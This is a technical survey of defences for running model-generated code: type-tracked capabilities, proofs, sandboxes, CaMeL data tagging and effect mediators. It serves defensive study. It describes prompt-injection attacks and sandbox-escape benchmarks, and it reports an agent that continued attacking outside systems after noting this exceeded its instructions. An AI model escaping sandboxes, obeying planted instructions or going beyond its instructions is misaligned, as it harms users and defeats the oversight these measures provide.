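A false alarm does the app little harm, since the harness can request another parser. But retries also give harmful code more chances to get past an unreliable reviewer. Suppose a hostile note makes the model write a harmful parser every time, and the reviewer has an independent 79% chance of catching each one. It catches three in a row only 49% of the time, so a harness that allows three attempts runs a harmful parser in about half of such cases. Even if a harness retries after a crash, it should therefore stop or ask a person after a security rejection.

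The text under review can also manipulate the reviewer (Shashank, 2026, *FCP*). If the model copies the stranger's note into the parser as a comment, the reviewer receives the same hostile instruction. Removing comments helps, but the note can also remain in quoted text that the program uses. A fixed checker such as STELP's grammar has its own flaws, but it doesn't take instructions from the program it is checking.

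### Types that list permissions

In many programming languages, each value has a type, such as number or text, and a compiler rejects code that uses a value of the wrong type. Some type systems can also track permissions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that uses one of these type systems to check code that agents write in Scala 3. Each permission is a capability, a value that code must hold to use a resource such as a folder or a network connection. The compiler records in a function's type which capabilities the function might use. If there are none, the function can only compute a result from its inputs.

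The trades app could require a parser that turns text into a list of trades and has no capabilities. A parser that sends the trades to a website needs network access, so the compiler would reject it however the model had written it. This approach also restricts the language, because TACIT forbids Scala features that would let code hide a capability from the compiler, such as looking up functions by name at run time. The compiler's checks are also conservative, so it rejects some functions that would never misuse a capability.

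Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets, running 131 trials with each of two models. In 120 of each model's trials, the project contained hostile text, and in the other 11 the user tried to get the secrets directly. With the types, no secret reached the agent's output. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in eleven. The result is convincing because it rests on the compiler's rules rather than the model's resistance to attack. The protection still requires the compiler and the library of permitted functions to be correct, and it doesn't cover slow leaks, such as a program that reveals a secret through its running time.

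The overhead was small. Compiling took less than a second, and between 0.3% and 8% of programs needed a retry, depending on the model and the tasks. On customer-service tasks, three models did slightly better than with ordinary tool calls.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar types to programs that a model writes while a larger program is running. The compiler checks all of the generated code in the context where it will run, and none of it runs unless all of it passes. In one example, an account has a balance of 100, and the model's code subtracts 50 and then returns a sentence where the surrounding program needs a number. With exec(), the balance could change before the error appeared, but LACUNA rejects the code before it runs, so the balance stays at 100.

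LACUNA was harder for the models to use. The compiler rejected 8.6% of programs in a research test and 22.4% in retail customer service. It rejected 89% of one weaker model's programs in the telecoms tasks. Over 392 customer-service tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with tool calls. The paper's abstract describes these results as "on par", which understates the 14-point gap.

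Prompt injections succeeded in 8 of 1,898 trials. Zhao and colleagues explain that types can't stop an attacker who misuses a permission the task needs. If an agent may send payments, for example, a hostile instruction might still get it to pay the wrong person. They also warn that "Well-typed is not correct", as with the misread date.

The main practical obstacle is that most agent frameworks use Python, which has no comparable type system, and the permission tracking in Scala is still experimental. In *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), Amazon researchers chose Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. An agent can write new tools for itself, and each tool's type lists the permissions it requests, so a person can see them without reading the code. Lean also checks proofs about the harness, for example that an agent can't give a sub-agent more authority than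 it has. The researchers specify what each proof doesn't cover. For example, the proof that a file path can't lead out of the permitted folders covers only the text of the path, so the harness has to check at run time for links that point elsewhere.

### Programs that come with a proof

George Necula and Peter Lee proposed a way to accept code from an untrusted producer in 1996, and Necula developed it in his 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code*. It works like this:

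1. The receiver states a rule, for example that a program may read only the memory set aside for it.
2. The producer supplies a program and a formal proof that the program obeys the rule.
3. The receiver's checker goes through the proof and confirms that each step is valid and that the proof concerns this program and this rule.
4. The receiver runs the program only if the whole proof is valid.

A checker can mechanically verify a proof that a program is safe, even if finding the proof took ingenuity. This is compatible with Rice's theorem because the checker doesn't have to work out for itself whether a program is safe. It rejects any program that lacks a valid proof, including safe ones.

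The method suits language models because nobody has to trust the producer. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system in which an agent can try as many proofs as its budget allows, but only the kernel of the proof assistant Coq, the small core that checks each step, can accept one. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports a project in which Claude models wrote all the code and proofs, and people reviewed only the specifications, the formal statements of what the code should do.

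How often models succeed depends heavily on the language. Dafny and Verus (which works with Rust) use automatic solvers to fill in much of a proof. Lean leaves more of the proof to the model but requires trust in only a small kernel, as *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) explains. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tests whether models can write verified programs from formal specifications. Its largest set consists of Lean problems from *Proving the Coding Interview* (2025).

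| Test | Tasks | Language | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A benchmark for vericoding* | 4,006 | Lean | 38.0% for GPT-5, 12.7% for the next-best model |
| *A benchmark for vericoding* | 157 | Dafny | 76.4% for the best model |
| *A benchmark for vericoding* | 157 | Verus | 30.7% for the best model |
| *Goedel-Code-Prover*, figures for Gemini-3-Flash | 77 | Dafny, Verus, Lean | 40.3%, 24.7%, 7.8% |
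| *Goedel-Code-Prover*, its own system | The same 77 | Lean | 62.3% |

Models score higher when they only have to restore missing hints in an existing Dafny program. The best result on that task rose from about 68% to about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Current models would probably do better on all these tests. Their success in formal mathematics is weak evidence for this, because *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) cautions that those results may not carry over to proofs about programs.

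Even at 76%, a harness would have no verified program for about one request in four. But the tests require proof that a program solves its task, and proving that a parser never uses the network should usually be much easier. Developers could also write the no-network rule once, before release, and apply it to every parser.

Time is another limit on checking larger programs. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Claude Code wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for one stage of a compiler, while researchers guided it and reviewed the result. Danial and Khan (2026) note in *TrustedCode* that verification tools offer little support for Python, so they have a model translate each Python program into a language that provers can handle. They tried this on ten programs. If the model translates a program wrongly, the proof applies to a different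 program. Even a valid proof may not cover everything that happens when the program runs.

### Who writes the specification?

A proof that the parser is correct needs a formal statement of what "correct" means. The developers can specify in advance that the table must have one trade for each data row, but not whether the day or the month comes first in a file from a broker they have never heard of. *P³* (2026), which presents another system for generating programs with proofs, leaves users responsible for making sure their specifications are adequate. If the model writes the specification itself, it can repeat the misreading it made in the program, as it can when it writes its own tests, and the proof will still be valid.

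Shashank tested how far models' own checks can be trusted. One of his ten programming tasks asks for a function that calculates the total at an online checkout. Shipping is free on orders of $50 or more, and adding items must never lower the amount charged. These rules conflict because a $49.99 cart costs $54.98 with shipping, while a $50.00 cart costs $50.00. Three models each noticed the conflict, resolved it in their own way, and wrote between 134 and 745 tests. Each model's program passed all of its own tests but broke one of the rules.

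The same thing happened in all ten tasks. Shashank had planted a conflict in each one that guaranteed this result, so it doesn't show how often models break ordinary requests. It does show that a program can break the request and still pass all of the hundreds of tests its author wrote for it. Agreement between models was not much better evidence that a program followed the request, because all three models resolved the conflict the same way in nine of the ten tasks.

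His system, FCP, has two models independently translate each requirement into formal logic. A solver then looks for a case in which the two versions disagree, and the user decides what should happen in that case. FCP found nine of the ten planted conflicts before any program existed. It wrongly certified 3 of the 33 rule violations in the finished programs, all in one task with an ambiguous phrase that both models had interpreted the same way. In the trades app, if both models assumed the same wrong date order, FCP would miss the error, as would a vote among parsers that shared the assumption.

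## How much does a sandbox contain?

Suppose a hostile note makes the model write a parser that sends the user's trades to a website, and the checker misses it. A sandbox with no network connection still keeps the trades from leaving, unless the program can exploit a flaw in the software that enforces this limit. The kinds of sandbox differ mainly in how much software they rely on to enforce it.

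### What each kind shares with its host

The host is the computer that runs the sandbox. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, controls files, memory and network connections, and programs request these through system calls. A fault in the code behind any system call may let a program bypass its restrictions. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, exploits of such faults are the most common kind.

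A restricted interpreter, such as Langroid's filtered eval(), shares the most with the harness because the generated program runs inside the harness's own process. A single gap in the filter can expose the harness's memory, files and passwords.

A separate process has its own memory, and Linux can restrict it further. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that lets a program read only certain folders, connect only to certain addresses and make only certain system calls. The host's kernel enforces most of these rules, so Wang and Zheng have to trust it, and they exclude kernel faults from the attacks that Sandlock is meant to stop.

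A container gives a program its own view of the files, users and network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that one kernel flaw is enough for the program to escape.

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the generated program and the host. This user-space kernel, so called because it runs as an ordinary program, answers the generated program's system calls itself. It makes only a small set of calls to the host and by default can't open new network connections on the host. An attacker usually has to break through both layers to reach the host, according to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*. Some software runs more slowly or not at all under gVisor, because gVisor needs its own version of every kernel feature that a program uses.

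A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own complete kernel. It shares the hardware through a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into several virtual ones. An attacker who takes over the inner kernel normally still needs a fault in the hypervisor or in the code that imitates disks and network cards. The gVisor project, which offers a competing design, reasonably argues that virtual machines aren't automatically safer, because this device code can be more complicated than a simple system call.

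JavaScript isolates can share a single process, and V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, keeps their memory separate. Varda and colleagues concede that security faults are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors. Cloudflare therefore installs V8 patches within hours, adds a second sandbox around the first and separates customers by assessed risk.

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that browsers and servers can run. A module gets its own block of memory and can call only the outside functions the host passes to it. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) lists WebAssembly engines among the memory-safe environments for untrusted code. A parser written in Python would need a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly.

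| Isolation | What the program shares with its host | Approximate start-up time | Code that must be free of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter | The harness's process, memory and permissions | Almost none | The interpreter and every filter in it |
| Restricted process | The kernel and selected files | 6 to 30 ms | The kernel and the restricting tool |
| Container | The kernel | 300 ms | The kernel, the container software and its settings |
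| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A small part of the kernel's functions | 200 ms | Either gVisor's kernel or the part of the host's that it uses |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The hardware, through a hypervisor | 100 ms | The hypervisor and its device code |
| JavaScript isolate | The process and the engine | A few ms | V8, or the layers around it |
| WebAssembly | The process and the functions passed in | Depends on the engine | The engine and those functions |

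The figure for isolates comes from Cloudflare, and the other times in the table come from Wang and Zheng. The 6-millisecond tool is their own.

### Start-up time and memory

Varda and colleagues at Cloudflare say that an isolate uses a few megabytes of memory and a container uses hundreds. A server with 64 gigabytes to spare could hold about 200 containers of 300 megabytes each, or about 20,000 isolates of three megabytes each. Cloudflare, which sells the isolates, publishes no measurements to support its figures, but a large difference is plausible because an isolate doesn't need its own operating-system environment.

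Sources disagree about how quickly microVMs start. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* claims that they start slowly and use a lot of memory when idle, compared with ordinary containers. But in Wang and Zheng's comparison, a Firecracker microVM starts three times as fast as a Docker container running without administrator rights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that the hosting service E2B boots Firecracker machines in under 200 milliseconds. Start-up time depends on what a provider has prepared in advance, so developers should measure it with their own programs.

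For many Python programs, the choice of sandbox affects startup time less than the packages do. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an environment took 17.4 seconds to become ready when it first had to download an image containing three common packages. Even with the packages already on disk and compiled, importing just one of them took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds.

Their system, Readie, saves snapshots of a sandbox's memory after it has loaded a set of packages, and starts each request from a fresh copy of the most suitable snapshot. On their server, the start-up time in seconds was roughly

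T = 0.32 + 0.0031 · M + I,

where M is the size of the snapshot in megabytes and I is the time needed to import any packages it lacks. A 100-megabyte snapshot with everything a program needs would take 0.63 seconds. A larger snapshot covers more programs, but every program that uses it then has to wait for packages it may not need.

With 33 snapshots, 1,535 test programs took an average of 0.77 seconds to start, compared with about 4.9 seconds with one large image containing nearly all the packages. The snapshot average rose to 1.86 seconds on a separate set of programs generated without knowledge of the ones used to plan the snapshots. The trades parser would gain little from Readie because it imports only Python's own csv module.

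### Limits on the network, time and memory

The simplest network rule is to allow no connections. Cloudflare's service has a setting for this, and NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists control of outgoing connections as a mandatory measure. The trades parser needs only the uploaded file, so it still works under this rule.

If a parser also had to convert currencies, the developers might put an exchange-rate service on an allowlist. Wang and Zheng consider an allowlist of addresses necessary but not sufficient, because one address can serve many purposes. If the rate service shares its address with a file-hosting service, a harmful parser could upload the trades to the file-hosting service. Sandlock can also restrict the host name, the path and the type of request, so that a program can read one page and make no other requests.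 The sandbox has to decrypt a request to apply such a rule to an encrypted connection. This works only if the developers make the program trust the sandbox's certificate. Here it would be easier for the harness to fetch the exchange rate and pass it to the parser as a number.

Time limits have to work from outside the generated program, because code in the same process might disable them. The trades app stops each parser after ten seconds. If 1% of a million parsers looped forever, they would waste about 28 hours of processor time in total. Without the limit, 64 such parsers could occupy a 64-core server until somebody noticed.

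A program can also use so much memory that other customers' programs fail. A Linux kernel feature called cgroups can cap the memory and processor time of a group of processes. Sandlock counts the memory a program requests instead of using cgroups. Wang and Zheng think this is enough for faulty code, but recommend cgroups against programs that deliberately try to exhaust the kernel's memory. gVisor relies on the host's cgroups, so a developer who chooses it for its strong isolation still has to set these limits separately.

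### When one request affects the next

Developers can avoid most of the start-up time by keeping an environment open, but anything one program leaves behind is then available to the next. Suppose the harness runs every customer's parser in the same Python session. The first customer's parser stores a table under the name "trades". The second customer's parser can't read its file, prints a message and ends without storing anything. The harness then finds the first customer's "trades" table, which passes the column check because it is valid, and shows it to the second customer.

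A hostile program can do more damage if it changes a library function that later parsers call. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* therefore recommends a new sandbox for each session. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on a sandbox OpenAI used with its GPT models, where one session could read files that a user had uploaded in another.

Readie can keep a sandbox open for requests from the same session, so those requests share variables and loaded packages. This is safer than sharing a sandbox between customers, but a hostile note in a customer's first file could still affect the parser for their second file.

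Fresh copies of a snapshot avoid this problem because the requests don't share live memory. But some packages in the snapshot alter other packages when they load, so a program may behave differently because of a package it never imported. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest leaving such packages out of the snapshots and loading them only when a program imports them.

### Testing whether the limits work

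A well-designed sandbox can still be misconfigured. SandboxEval, by Rabin and colleagues, is a set of 51 short Python tests that developers can run inside a sandbox to find out what a generated program could do there. Nineteen look for information about the system and its files, 17 test what a program can do with those files, and 15 cover outside communication and dangerous operations such as filling the disk or shutting down the computer.

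Rabin and colleagues tried the suite on Dyff, a platform for evaluating AI systems. Dyff ran untrusted code in gVisor containers without administrator rights, blocked nearly all network traffic, and limited time and resources. It prevented every attempt at outside communication and every dangerous operation on the list. Programs could still read environment variables, which are named settings that a process receives when it starts. Some of these contained keys, so the researchers reviewed which variables the container needed.

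On a research laptop without a sandbox, all the communication tests succeeded, and so did the attempts to restart or shut down the computer.

To avoid damage, Rabin and colleagues replaced some dangerous actions with safer checks, such as whether a program had permission to change a file. Their tests also use ordinary functions and don't try to exploit faults in the kernel or gVisor. A good result therefore means the settings work against ordinary attempts, but it is little evidence that they would stop a determined attacker.

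*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, March 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures what a language model could do as such an attacker. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, built 18 tasks, each with a deliberate weakness in a container or the software around it. The model gets a command line inside the container and has to read a file outside it. The container runs in a virtual machine, so a model that escapes is still isolated from the researchers' own systems.

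Eight tasks involve the software that runs containers, six involve the kernel, and four involve Kubernetes, which manages containers across many computers. Experts rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5. In the first round, each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% |
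| GPT-5.2 | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did well on the two easiest levels, which mostly involved bad settings such as a container with too many privileges. They succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to repeat them.

Those limits lasted about two months. When Marchand and colleagues tested newer models, Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. The sandbox had crashed in all 14 of its failed attempts. The newer models had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the first group, so the larger token budget may explain part of the improvement.

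Every weakness was a known one that the researchers had added on purpose, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model can escape from a well-configured, fully updated container. It also excludes attacks on the hypervisor. But insecure settings are common. Rabin and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges, although not every such privilege allows an escape.

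Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a restricted container inside it.

The models in the benchmark could run one command, study the result and try another. In the trades app, the model writes at most three programs per file and receives only error messages. These limits make it much harder for a model to find a way out of the sandbox by experimenting, but they offer less protection against an attacker who works out an exploit elsewhere and puts the instructions in an uploaded file.

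### The failures of July to October 2026

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and got into Hugging Face's production systems. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) explains that the layer that failed was a package proxy, an allowlisted service that fetched software packages.

The same month, researchers at Accomplish AI reported that they had got Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent out of a virtual machine on a Mac. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* attributes the escape to a flaw in the Linux kernel and adds that Cowork now reportedly runs in the cloud by default.

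In October, the security company AIR reported a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation. Smalley (2026) writes in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that AIR had found no sign of attackers using the flaw and that Vercel didn't yet have a fix.

None of these accounts attributes the problem to a hypervisor, so they don't contradict the advice to use one, but they make the software around the isolation layer look more important. GitLab points out that if a program can take over a service on its allowlist, it can reach everything that service can reach, so developers have to secure and update those services as part of the sandbox. A virtual machine also gives less protection to folders that the host shares with it, and Accomplish AI recommends that users who still run Cowork locally restrict those folders.

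In the OpenAI incident, one agent noted that attacking outside systems went beyond its instructions and continued anyway. SandboxEscapeBench couldn't have provided this evidence, because it tells models to escape. However, SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* stresses that the OpenAI test used reduced safeguards and didn't represent a typical business deployment.

If the trades app's parser runs without network access, its sandbox needs neither a package proxy nor a filter that separates good connections from bad ones. Those were two of the three layers that failed.

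### What perfect isolation leaves open

Even a flawless sandbox can't stop a parser from reading 4 March as 3 April. NVIDIA explicitly excludes inaccurate output from its sandbox guidance and treats it as the user's responsibility.

Isolation also cannot prevent a program from misusing a permission it needs. If a user on a platform like Zite asks for an automation that pays invoices, the sandbox has to let the program reach the payment service. The program can then pay the wrong supplier, or pay the right one twice, without violating any of the sandbox's restrictions.

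The program's output can also do harm after it leaves the sandbox. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, found ways past the boundaries of the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that trusted software outside would later run, load or accept as safe, without breaking the sandbox itself. Exploiting the flaws requires a developer to trust a project that an attacker has tampered with. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that the researchers consider this an everyday risk and disagree that the flaws are hard to exploit.

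The trades app is exposed in the same way if it displays its table as a web page. A harmful parser could put a script in the notes column, and the user's browser might run it with access to the user's account. The harness can prevent this by treating every cell as untrusted and displaying it as plain text. If the app saves parsers to reuse, it should keep running them in the sandbox at least until a developer has reviewed them.

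## Can each effect be checked instead of the code?

An effect is an operation that changes something outside the generated program, such as a payment, a database write or a sent message. The trades parser needs no effects, because it only returns a table. When a program pays invoices, the harness can check each call to the payment service, whatever the rest of the program contains.

### Giving the program only what it needs

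Developers can first limit which effects a program is able to request. In the chat-room example by Varda and colleagues, the harness creates an object for one room, passes it to the program under the name CHAT_ROOM and blocks all internet access. The object is a capability, like the ones that TACIT tracks in Scala programs. If a user asks what Alice has written lately, the model might produce this:

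```
const recent = await env.CHAT_ROOM.getHistory(500);
return recent.filter(m => m.author === "alice");
```

The getHistory function runs in the harness, outside the sandbox, and returns only the messages. The program can't read another room, because it has no reference to one.

Some programs have to use an ordinary web service that requires a secret key. With credential injection, the program sends its request without the key, and the harness adds the key before forwarding the request. The program never has the key, so it can't leak it, but it can still misuse the service while it runs.

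Varda and colleagues prefer narrow functions to filters on web requests, because a filter has to account for every header and parameter that could change what a request does. For payments, a function such as pay_invoice(number) allows less harm than send_money(account, amount).

A capability doesn't determine what a program does with the functions it receives. The chat-room object also includes a function for posting, so a program that should only summarise Alice's messages could post something in the room instead.

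### How CaMeL tracks data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL to check the arguments of each call as well. They presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants to send Bob a reminder and whose last email contains Bob's address. The program looks roughly like this:

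```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's address", email, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails or files. It writes the whole program in a restricted form of Python.
2. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program.
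3. When the program needs something from outside text, the interpreter calls a second model, which can read the email but has no tools. It has to return a value of a fixed type, here an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. Policies are short Python functions.

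Suppose an attacker's email contains an instruction to forward all the user's messages to a stranger. The planning model never reads the email, so the program has no forwarding step. The attacker can still make the second model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison's earlier design, which separated the two models but had no tags, was open to this attack. In CaMeL, the tag shows that the address came from an email, and the policy can block its use or require the user's approval first.

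The trades app couldn't use CaMeL to write its parser, because the planning model would never see the file's layout. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a related limit for tasks whose steps are set out in untrusted data. This hardly matters for the parser, since the harness can run it without any capabilities.

### Benchmark results and costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with attacks planted in the data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, once with its policies off and once with them on. Some of the attacked runs never finished, so the last column counts only those that did.

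| Model | Policies | Tasks solved without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Separating the two models stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. The policies stopped the rest but cut the number of solved tasks by almost half.

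Two of the five successful attacks involved a task where the user asks the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named, which undid the separation that was supposed to protect the agent.

CaMeL's results on the whole benchmark vary. In an adapted run for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the competing system that the paper presents, completed 59. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 tasks without attacks, and it completed 49. At least 17 of the others failed because CaMeL refused the plan.

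CaMeL also needs more tokens. With GPT-4o, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

### Leaks and successors

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can lose track of a secret. In this program, which follows their example, the account balance is secret:

```
rich = True
poor = True
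if balance > 10000:
    poor = False
if poor:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("stranger@example.com", "over 10,000")
```

If the balance is 50,000, the interpreter sets "poor" to False and tags it as secret. It then skips the line that would change "rich", so it never tags that variable. Because "rich" is still True and untagged, the email goes out and reveals something about the balance. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes CaMeL's strict mode as also tagging values that depend on a secret decision, but this mode can't tag an assignment that never runs. An attacker would struggle to get the planning model to write such a program, because that model never receives the attacker's text. But the example shows that checking every call can still miss a leak if the tracking misses it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a simpler,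 purpose-built language, in which such tracking would be easier.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent calls another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. One read job applications from a database, a second summarised them, and a third was supposed to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. A hostile instruction in the database survived in the summary. The third agent received the summary as part of its user's request and treated it as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

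The repair sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the repair, so the weakness seems real but rare in that test.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen, and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The planning model isn't shown the screen, so it has to write branches in advance for everything that might appear there. An attacker can't add a branch but can steer the program into an existing one, for instance with an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice.

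### The program proposes and a mediator commits

CaMeL's policies check whether a call is allowed, but not whether it is the call that the user's request requires. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a stricter check for device drivers, the programs that operate a computer's hardware. The paper assumes that a model rewrites the driver for each installation and that an attacker may control the model.

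In their design, the generated driver can't operate the device. It can only propose effects to a mediator, a fixed program written by people, which holds the original request and performs an effect only if it matches. Here is their example of a write to a disk:

1. The operating system asks for eight blocks of data from memory area B to go to the disk, starting at block 100. The mediator keeps this request and passes it to the driver.
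2. The driver asks which places in the disk's queue are free. With the answer, it receives a token that is valid for one proposal.
3. The driver proposes to write eight blocks from area B in a free place, but starting at block 200.
4. The mediator compares the proposal with the request it holds. The operation, length and memory area match, and the place in the queue is free, but 200 is not 100.
5. The mediator refuses, and nothing reaches the disk.

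If the driver had proposed block 100, the mediator would have sent the command itself and read the result from the disk instead of relying on the driver's report.

Other safeguards would probably miss this mistake. Hardware that controls access to memory would allow the access, because area B is the right one. A monitor that checks only whether commands are safe for the disk would accept block 200, because it is a valid block. Testing the driver beforehand would catch the mistake only if a test happened to use the address that triggers it.

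Hu and colleagues considered requiring a proof that each new driver is correct. They argue that a proof is about the code, but harm happens when a program runs. The run can differ from what was proved if the proof assumes something false about the hardware, the compiler has a fault, or the program that runs isn't the one that was proved correct. They concede that a system verified all the way down to the machine wouldn't need a mediator. But every new driver needs a new proof, while the mediator's rules stay the same.

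This argument is somewhat weaker for the trades app, because its harness can pass the interpreter exactly the text it has checked. But the interpreter could still have faults, and producing a new proof for every request would be a heavy burden.

Hu and colleagues proposed the mediator in a position paper and have not built it or measured anything, so nobody knows how much it would slow a driver down or how large it would have to be.

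### Six conditions, applied to payments

A mediator can work only if it can interpret the effects and control all of them. Hu and colleagues list six conditions for this. The last column of the table applies them to payments, which the paper doesn't discuss.

| Condition | What it requires | Disk | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | One effect shows which operation it belongs to | The command is labelled as a write | The call is labelled as a transfer |
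| Observable inputs | The mediator sees everything its rule depends on | The request and the permitted memory area | The approved invoice and the supplier's details |
| Correlatability | The mediator can match effects to requests and put them in order | One proposal for each request | One invoice number for each payment |
| Completeness | No effect can bypass the mediator | The driver has no direct access to the disk | The program has no bank key and no other connection |
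| Enumerable outcomes | The mediator knows every possible result | Success, error or partial write | Accepted, refused or no reply |
| Explicit durability | A separate step confirms that the result will last | A command that makes the data survive a crash | A status that separates "settled" from "accepted" |

The first three conditions depend on the interface, and developers can meet the other three through engineering. An agent that pays by clicking on a bank's website fails the first condition, because the coordinates of a click don't identify what it does. If the agent calls a payment function instead, the mediator can determine what each call does.

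Suppose a company asks an app to pay this week's approved invoices, and a model writes the program. The mediator could divide the fields of each payment like this:

| Field | Where the mediator gets it | What the program may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own account | The company's settings | Nothing |
| Supplier's account | A register that only staff can change | Nothing |
| Amount and currency | The approved invoice | Nothing |
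| Invoice | The list of approved, unpaid invoices | Any invoice on the list |
| Date | Today and the due date | Any working day between them |
| Message to the supplier | The invoice number | Nothing |

The program doesn't get to choose the message because it could use free text to send confidential data to a supplier.

If an invoice for €840 from a printing firm contains a note with "new bank details", the program may follow the note and propose a payment to the new account. The mediator compares the account with the register and refuses the payment. It also refuses a payment of €8,400 for this invoice. If the program proposes the same invoice twice, the second proposal fails because the mediator has already marked the invoice as paid.

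The program can still use its choices badly. It could schedule every payment for today and overdraw the account, so the mediator needs a rule about the balance too. It could also propose nothing, leaving the invoices unpaid. Hu and colleagues explicitly exclude such failures from their guarantee.

### Holding effects back, undoing them or asking a person

A payment can be correct by itself and still be wrong as part of a task that fails halfway. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, the agent can cancel the hotel, perhaps for a fee, but it can't take back the email.

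Their system, Atomix, therefore makes the reservations at once and cancels them if the task fails. It holds irreversible effects, such as emails and bank transfers, until the whole task is ready to commit. In a test, Atomix sent all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones.

Mohammadi and colleagues also made tool calls fail at random in simulated retail tasks. At a failure rate of 30%, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving anything wrong behind. Restarting from a saved state did almost as well, with 16 (53%), while six other methods finished between 0% and 7%. So the main advantage of Atomix over a restart is its control of irreversible effects. That control depends on developers classifying each effect correctly, because Atomix won't hold back a transfer they have labelled as reversible.

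Rollback restores an earlier state exactly, so it works only for things the system controls. Cloudflare's file tool, for example, reverses a whole batch of changes if one fails. For outside services, developers can use compensation, a second operation meant to offset the first. The saga pattern, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies to agents, divides a long task into steps and gives each one a compensating operation.

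A refund compensates for a payment but doesn't undo it. The recipient has to cooperate, and the company goes without its money until the refund arrives. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that payments and messages often can't be undone, and found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agents.

If the bank doesn't reply, the mediator can't tell whether the payment went through, so it shouldn't simply send a new one. Some payment services accept an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a caller repeats a request. The service uses it to recognise the repeat and avoid paying twice. For the printing firm, the invoice number could serve as the key.

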